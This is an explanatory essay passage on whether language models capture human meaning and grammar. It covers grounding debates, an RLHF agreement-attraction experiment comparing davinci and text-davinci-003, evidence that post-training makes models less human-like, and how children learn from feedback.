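On this account, a language model summarises the linguistic environment that people learn from. It captures how a community uses language, without modelling a speaker who has moods, a body and a conversation partner. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen compare it to a model of aerodynamics, which can succeed without explaining how engineers design aircraft. They therefore think it is a mistake to criticise language models for lacking a body. They also tell supporters to stop treating language models as models of cognition or the brain.

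A large collection of text mixes the usage of many communities in very unequal amounts. The authors use this to explain why the models' human-like behaviour is biased towards American English. The mixture also complicates their idea of a shared system. A "biscuit" is crisp and sweet in London but soft and bready in Atlanta, and a single vector for the word would blend the two. A large language model can often distinguish these meanings by context, but it has then recorded the meanings of several communities, and no actual speaker has learned from all of those communities. The account makes the testable prediction that a model should predict a person's behaviour better the more its training text resembles the language that person has experienced.

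They answer the grounding objection partly by arguing that speakers do the referring, so a model of meaning does not have to. They add that language itself becomes "partially grounded by proxy" because people with bodies have shaped its use. "Lemon" occurs near "sour" because lemons are sour, and a model can learn the connection without tasting one. Harnad also allows for indirect grounding through words, but considers it parasitic on direct grounding.

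Bender and Koller had already questioned the step from usage to text. They wrote that the slogan "meaning is use", often attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein, refers to people using language in the world to convey their intentions to others, not to the distribution of words in a corpus. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen also cite Wittgenstein, and this criticism is hard for them to answer. Strawson's directions are for referring to objects and people, but text preserves only part of the interaction that is supposed to give words their meaning. It can show that "cat" often occurs near "purr", but not which animals people were looking at when they said "cat". This weakens the article's conclusion that distributional methods are "uniquely capable of capturing meaning" more than it weakens the claim that shared patterns of use are part of meaning.

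In the 2024 article, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen still write that the models struggle to account for how words refer to things and how people use words they have learned, limitations already conceded in 2023. They had then described the models as limited in semantics, but in 2024 they assigned much of what was missing to the language user, so that a model could capture public meaning without it. Their view of meaning in the models became more favourable partly because they changed what they counted as meaning. Readers who count reference as part of meaning will still consider the models limited in semantics.

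### How much text explains

If language is partially grounded by proxy, researchers should be able to measure how much of people's bodily knowledge a model can recover from text. Xu and colleagues asked four language models to rate about 4,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, smell and involvement of the hands. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, report that the models' ratings matched people's most closely on qualities that do not directly involve the senses or movement, less closely on sensory qualities, and least closely on those involving movement. The two models also trained on images came closer than the text-only models to people's ratings of how easily a word calls up a mental picture.

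It may be possible to narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance, though such ratings are a source of information about the body.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, using 21 language models. It found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts. This result fits awkwardly with Contreras Kallens and Christiansen's view that people probably learn abstract words largely through other words, because models trained on text should then resemble people most closely on these words.

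In *Words and Worlds Both*, Vinaya, Trott and colleagues (2025) tested whether people draw on both kinds of information. They analysed data from 18 students who saw a concept and then a property, such as "APPLE" and "red", and pressed a button to say whether the property was true of the concept. For each pair, the researchers calculated one distance from word vectors (1 minus the cosine similarity) and another from people's ratings of how strongly each word involves the senses and parts of the body.

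Responses took about 950 milliseconds on average. When the property was true, people took about 22 milliseconds longer per standard deviation of distance between the word vectors, while distance based on bodily ratings had no reliable effect. When the property was false, they were 24 milliseconds faster per standard deviation of vector distance and 27 milliseconds faster per standard deviation of bodily distance. Recordings of brain activity also showed separate contributions from the two measures. These are small effects in a small sample, but they fit the article's claim that experience of language is only one influence on how an individual uses it. The vectors came from GloVe, a model much simpler than a large language model, so the bodily ratings might explain less if compared with a better text model.

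*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) discusses five case studies of how far word statistics account for people's responses. In one, people judged whether descriptions of unusual uses of objects, such as drying oneself with a shirt, made sense. Whether the object would serve the purpose explained about a third of the variance in their judgements, while GPT-3's word probabilities explained 13 per cent. In another, people read about a character who did or did not know that an object had moved, then completed a sentence about where the character would look for it. GPT-3's probabilities and a few control variables explained about 33 per cent of the variance between items, and adding whether the character knew about the move raised this to about 66 per cent.

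Word statistics did much better at predicting the N400 brain response, where GPT-3's probabilities accounted for everything that separate measures of plausibility and relatedness could explain. But they did not help predict how long people took to read sentences that contradicted the natural reading of "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke".

Most of these results come from GPT-3, and newer models may explain more. But researchers disagree about whether models that predict text better also predict human reading times better. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen expect that they sometimes will not, because a more accurate record of what a community writes is not necessarily a better model of any one reader.

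## Human feedback and human-like errors

In September 2025, Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues argued in the journal Linguistics Vanguard that a crucial difference between a child and a model that learns only from text is that the model never gets a reply. They argued that the extra training behind chatbots partly removes this difference, and that statistical learning doesn't fully explain how people acquire language. They call the article a position paper and its experiment preliminary.

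### From text model to chatbot

The extra training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If asked to "explain photosynthesis to a child", a base model may respond with similar requests, because such a list is plausible text. Developers therefore first train it on example requests with good answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people wrote roughly 13,000 of these examples, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

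The model then writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict how highly people would rate any answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using people's comparisons.

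Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give the ideal outcome of this balance:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 90 per cent and "are" 10 per cent, and the reward for "are" is higher by 2β. The odds of "are" then grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 45 per cent. Feedback can make a rare choice common, but it can't produce a choice to which the model gave zero probability.

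Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues treat the text-only model as an idealised statistical learner, because it lacks most human limits on memory and takes in a stretch of text all at once, whereas people hear one word after another. They treat RLHF as "idealized language feedback", which moves the model's language closer to what a community expects, as conversation partly does for a child. They don't claim that people learn or use language as the models do, or that RLHF is fully comparable with the social and cultural feedback people receive. The two kinds of feedback differ considerably, since a rater compares several finished answers, while a parent responds to one attempt from a child who usually wants something.

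### The agreement experiment

The authors used agreement attraction to test whether RLHF changes a model's grammar. Agreement attraction is the error of making a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of its subject, as in "the key to the cabinets are".

In preregistered experiments, they compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. Each model received the beginning of a sentence and instructions like those for human participants, including that the answer was "is" or "are". They then calculated how probable each verb was as the next word. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so each model completed each sentence only once.

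The subject and the second noun of each sentence could each be singular or plural, and the second noun was in either a prepositional phrase ("with the cats") or a relative clause ("who ate the cakes"). This gave eight types of sentence, and unrelated filler sentences made a ninth.

The authors rescaled the accuracies separately for people and for each model, so that the easiest type scored 1 and the hardest 0. These are the normalised scores for four of the types:

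| Beginning of sentence | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog with the cats | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| the dog who ate the cakes | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| the dogs who ate the cake | 0.67 | 0 | among the highest |
| the dogs who ate the cakes | about 0.85 | 0.08 | among the highest |

Both people and text-davinci-003 had the most trouble when a singular subject came before a plural noun, especially in a prepositional phrase. The base model, davinci, had little trouble with "the dog with the cats" but did poorly on relative clauses, even when both nouns were plural and so matched in number. Across the nine types, the correlation with human scores was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003.

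In raw accuracy, however, davinci was right 97 per cent of the time on sentences like "the dog with the cats", and text-davinci-003 only 28 per cent. People's normalised score of 0 means that this type was the hardest for them, not that they always got it wrong.

Finding people's raw accuracy requires knowing where the human data came from. The 2025 paper credits Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, but its abstract describes tests of neural networks only. The data very probably come from *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018), for which Linzen and Leonard recruited 384 people to choose between "is" and "are" after sentence beginnings of the same eight types, mixed with fillers.

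Linzen and Leonard's participants made errors in about 7 per cent of cases when the two nouns matched, and in 22.6 per cent when a singular subject preceded a plural noun in a relative clause. Combined with the normalised scores, these figures imply that people were right about 72 per cent of the time on sentences like "the dog with the cats". The base model was therefore about 25 percentage points more accurate than people, and text-davinci-003 about 44 points less accurate. The RLHF model had difficulty with the same sentences as people, but on the hardest type its accuracy was further from theirs than the base model's was. A correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it compares the pattern of high and low scores, not their overall level.

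### Was it the feedback?

A correlation based on nine points is imprecise. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.97 for text-davinci-003 and from −0.69 to 0.64 for davinci. The difference between the models is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The instructions may also have put davinci at a disadvantage, since a base model has not learned to follow them. This could explain part of its odd performance on some types, but not everything, because davinci did very well on others.

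A more serious problem is that the models differed in more than RLHF. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues describe both as GPT-3 models whose main difference was "seemingly" RLHF. However, OpenAI's model index, quoted on the site scuttle.klotz.me, placed text-davinci-003 in the later GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI trained on a mixture of text and code. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* also lists it under GPT-3.5. According to the index, text-davinci-003 improved on text-davinci-002, itself based on code-davinci-002, a base model for code completion. The natural base model for the comparison was therefore code-davinci-002, not davinci.

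Comparing text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 would also have helped. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 learned from human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples, while text-davinci-003 went through RLHF with a reward model. The 2024 conference abstract by Contreras Kallens and colleagues did include an instruction-tuned model, alongside the original davinci and the RLHF model. It covered agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of events. It reported that the RLHF model was significantly more human-like, including in its errors, and was less certain where people disagreed more. The abstract gives no scores, and the 2025 paper still cites the full manuscript as unpublished.

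Repeating the experiment is now difficult. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that access to davinci and text-davinci-003 would end on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for their replacements.

The authors suggest that RLHF amplified agreement errors that davinci had learned from its training text but rarely reproduced. Human raters may have preferred some answers with such errors without noticing them, and RLHF made the errors more common. The feedback would then have steered the model towards the preferences of a particular community, which fits the authors' view of models as records of a community's usage.

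The formula above shows that such amplification is possible, but the raters would have had to favour "the dog with the cats are" strongly enough to overcome a base model that was right 97 per cent of the time. The paper presents no rankings showing that they did. The explanation also assumes that text-davinci-003 started out as davinci.

### Studies of newer models

Later research shows that models can produce agreement attraction without human feedback. GPT-2 made such errors with singular subjects in the agreement tests of the grammar debate. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested 11 base models from four families, none of them instruction-tuned. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives a word. Researchers use surprisal to predict how long people take to read the word.

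The wrong verb "were" was on average 2.4 bits less surprising, or about five times as probable, after a beginning like "the slogan on the posters" than after "the slogan on the poster". All 11 models showed this effect, as human readers do. In another kind of relative clause, where the clause's subject comes after the misleading noun ("the marines that the officer"), the models gave conflicting results and none reproduced the human pattern.

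These results are compatible with davinci's 97 per cent, because an error can become five times as probable and still be less probable than the correct verb. But they mean that RLHF is not needed to explain why a language model has human-like difficulties with agreement. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or shallow shortcuts instead of a general agreement rule, since they struggle with some of the same complex sentences as people.

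On the separate question of whether further training makes models more human-like in general, an early study of OpenAI's models gave the authors some support. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested the models on 21 datasets and concluded that RLHF improved the models' ability to give human-like responses but made them worse at some tasks.

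More recent evidence mostly suggests the opposite. People tend to move long phrases within a sentence, and *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) examined whether models order phrases in a similar way. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, instruction-tuned models consistently matched human data less well than their base models did.

The largest comparison is by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. In one experiment, people judged whether items such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" were English words, and one participant wrongly rejected "seaplane". To do well, a model had to give a reasonable probability to each person's choices, including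 such mistakes.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people's responses better than their further-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Instruction tuning reduced the fit by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training for step-by-step reasoning by 0.14. These effects are small but were among the largest in psycholinguistics, the field of the agreement experiment. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The further-trained models also predicted the typical human answer less accurately, so their poorer fit did not come only from giving that answer more consistently.

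Binz and colleagues did not separate RLHF from other kinds of further training. Yuan and colleagues looked at preferences more directly, using answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. They trained Qwen and Llama models on these answers, giving extra weight to either the popular or the unpopular ones. Both approaches made the models worse at predicting new human answers than models trained on all the answers equally. Assigning the same weights at random hurt predictions at least as much. DPO also made models less human-like when they already fit human writing well.

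This is because the answers people prefer differ from the ones they would write. Someone may prefer a patient, thorough explanation but write a short, careless one. Yuan and colleagues show mathematically that if a model already matches human behaviour, any preference for some human answers over others moves it away from that behaviour. If the model does not match, feedback can make it fully human-like only if the rewards exactly correct the mismatch, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that real preferences do this.

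The 2025 result could therefore be correct for text-davinci-003 and agreement, but it is weak evidence that human feedback generally makes models' errors more like people's. Further training can make models more human-like if it uses the right data. Centaur, which was trained on people's responses in psychological experiments rather than on their preferences, as in RLHF, predicted responses in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better.

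### Do children learn from feedback?

How important feedback is for children does not depend on how these models behave. After Chomsky's attack on behaviourism, many researchers came to think feedback played little or no part in language learning. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite C. L. Baker (1979) and Gary Marcus (1993) for this view.

The old objection is that parents rarely correct children's grammar, and that children often ignore them when they do. This matters because children have to avoid plausible mistakes. A child who hears both "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book" might conclude that "donate the library a book" is also correct. Most English speakers find that last phrase odd, but a child who has never heard it can't tell whether it is wrong or just rare. If nobody corrects the child, something else has to prevent the mistake, such as an innate grammar.

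Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi replied in 2023 that researchers had focused too narrowly on explicit correction. In conversation, children constantly receive what they call communicative feedback, even from parents who never teach grammar. For example, an adult may nod or smile to show that they understood the child, or ask "what do you mean?" when they didn't.

This is a good answer to the claim that children get little feedback, but a weaker answer to the claim that they don't use it to learn grammar. A request for clarification does not identify the mistake, and the adult may just have misheard. Many errors also cause no misunderstanding. A parent will probably understand "the dogs is hungry," for example. This kind of feedback seems better suited to teaching children to be understood than to teaching them subject-verb agreement.

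Felicity Frinsel, Fabio Trecca and Christiansen provided more direct evidence about grammar in 2024. In three experiments, they taught participants artificial languages with complex patterns like the alternation between "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book". Participants needed feedback to learn these patterns. Being told that a response was right helped, as did being told that it was wrong, and feedback still helped when it came only some of the time or when the two kinds were mixed.

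So feedback does not have to be constant to teach a pattern, which weakens the objection that parents correct too rarely. But the participants were told explicitly whether they were right, and children seldom get that kind of feedback about grammar. Babies learn new sound patterns faster when adults respond to their babbling, which is evidence that more natural responses help with the sounds of language. Neither Frinsel's experiments nor the observations of everyday conversation show that a nod or a puzzled look can help children learn grammar.
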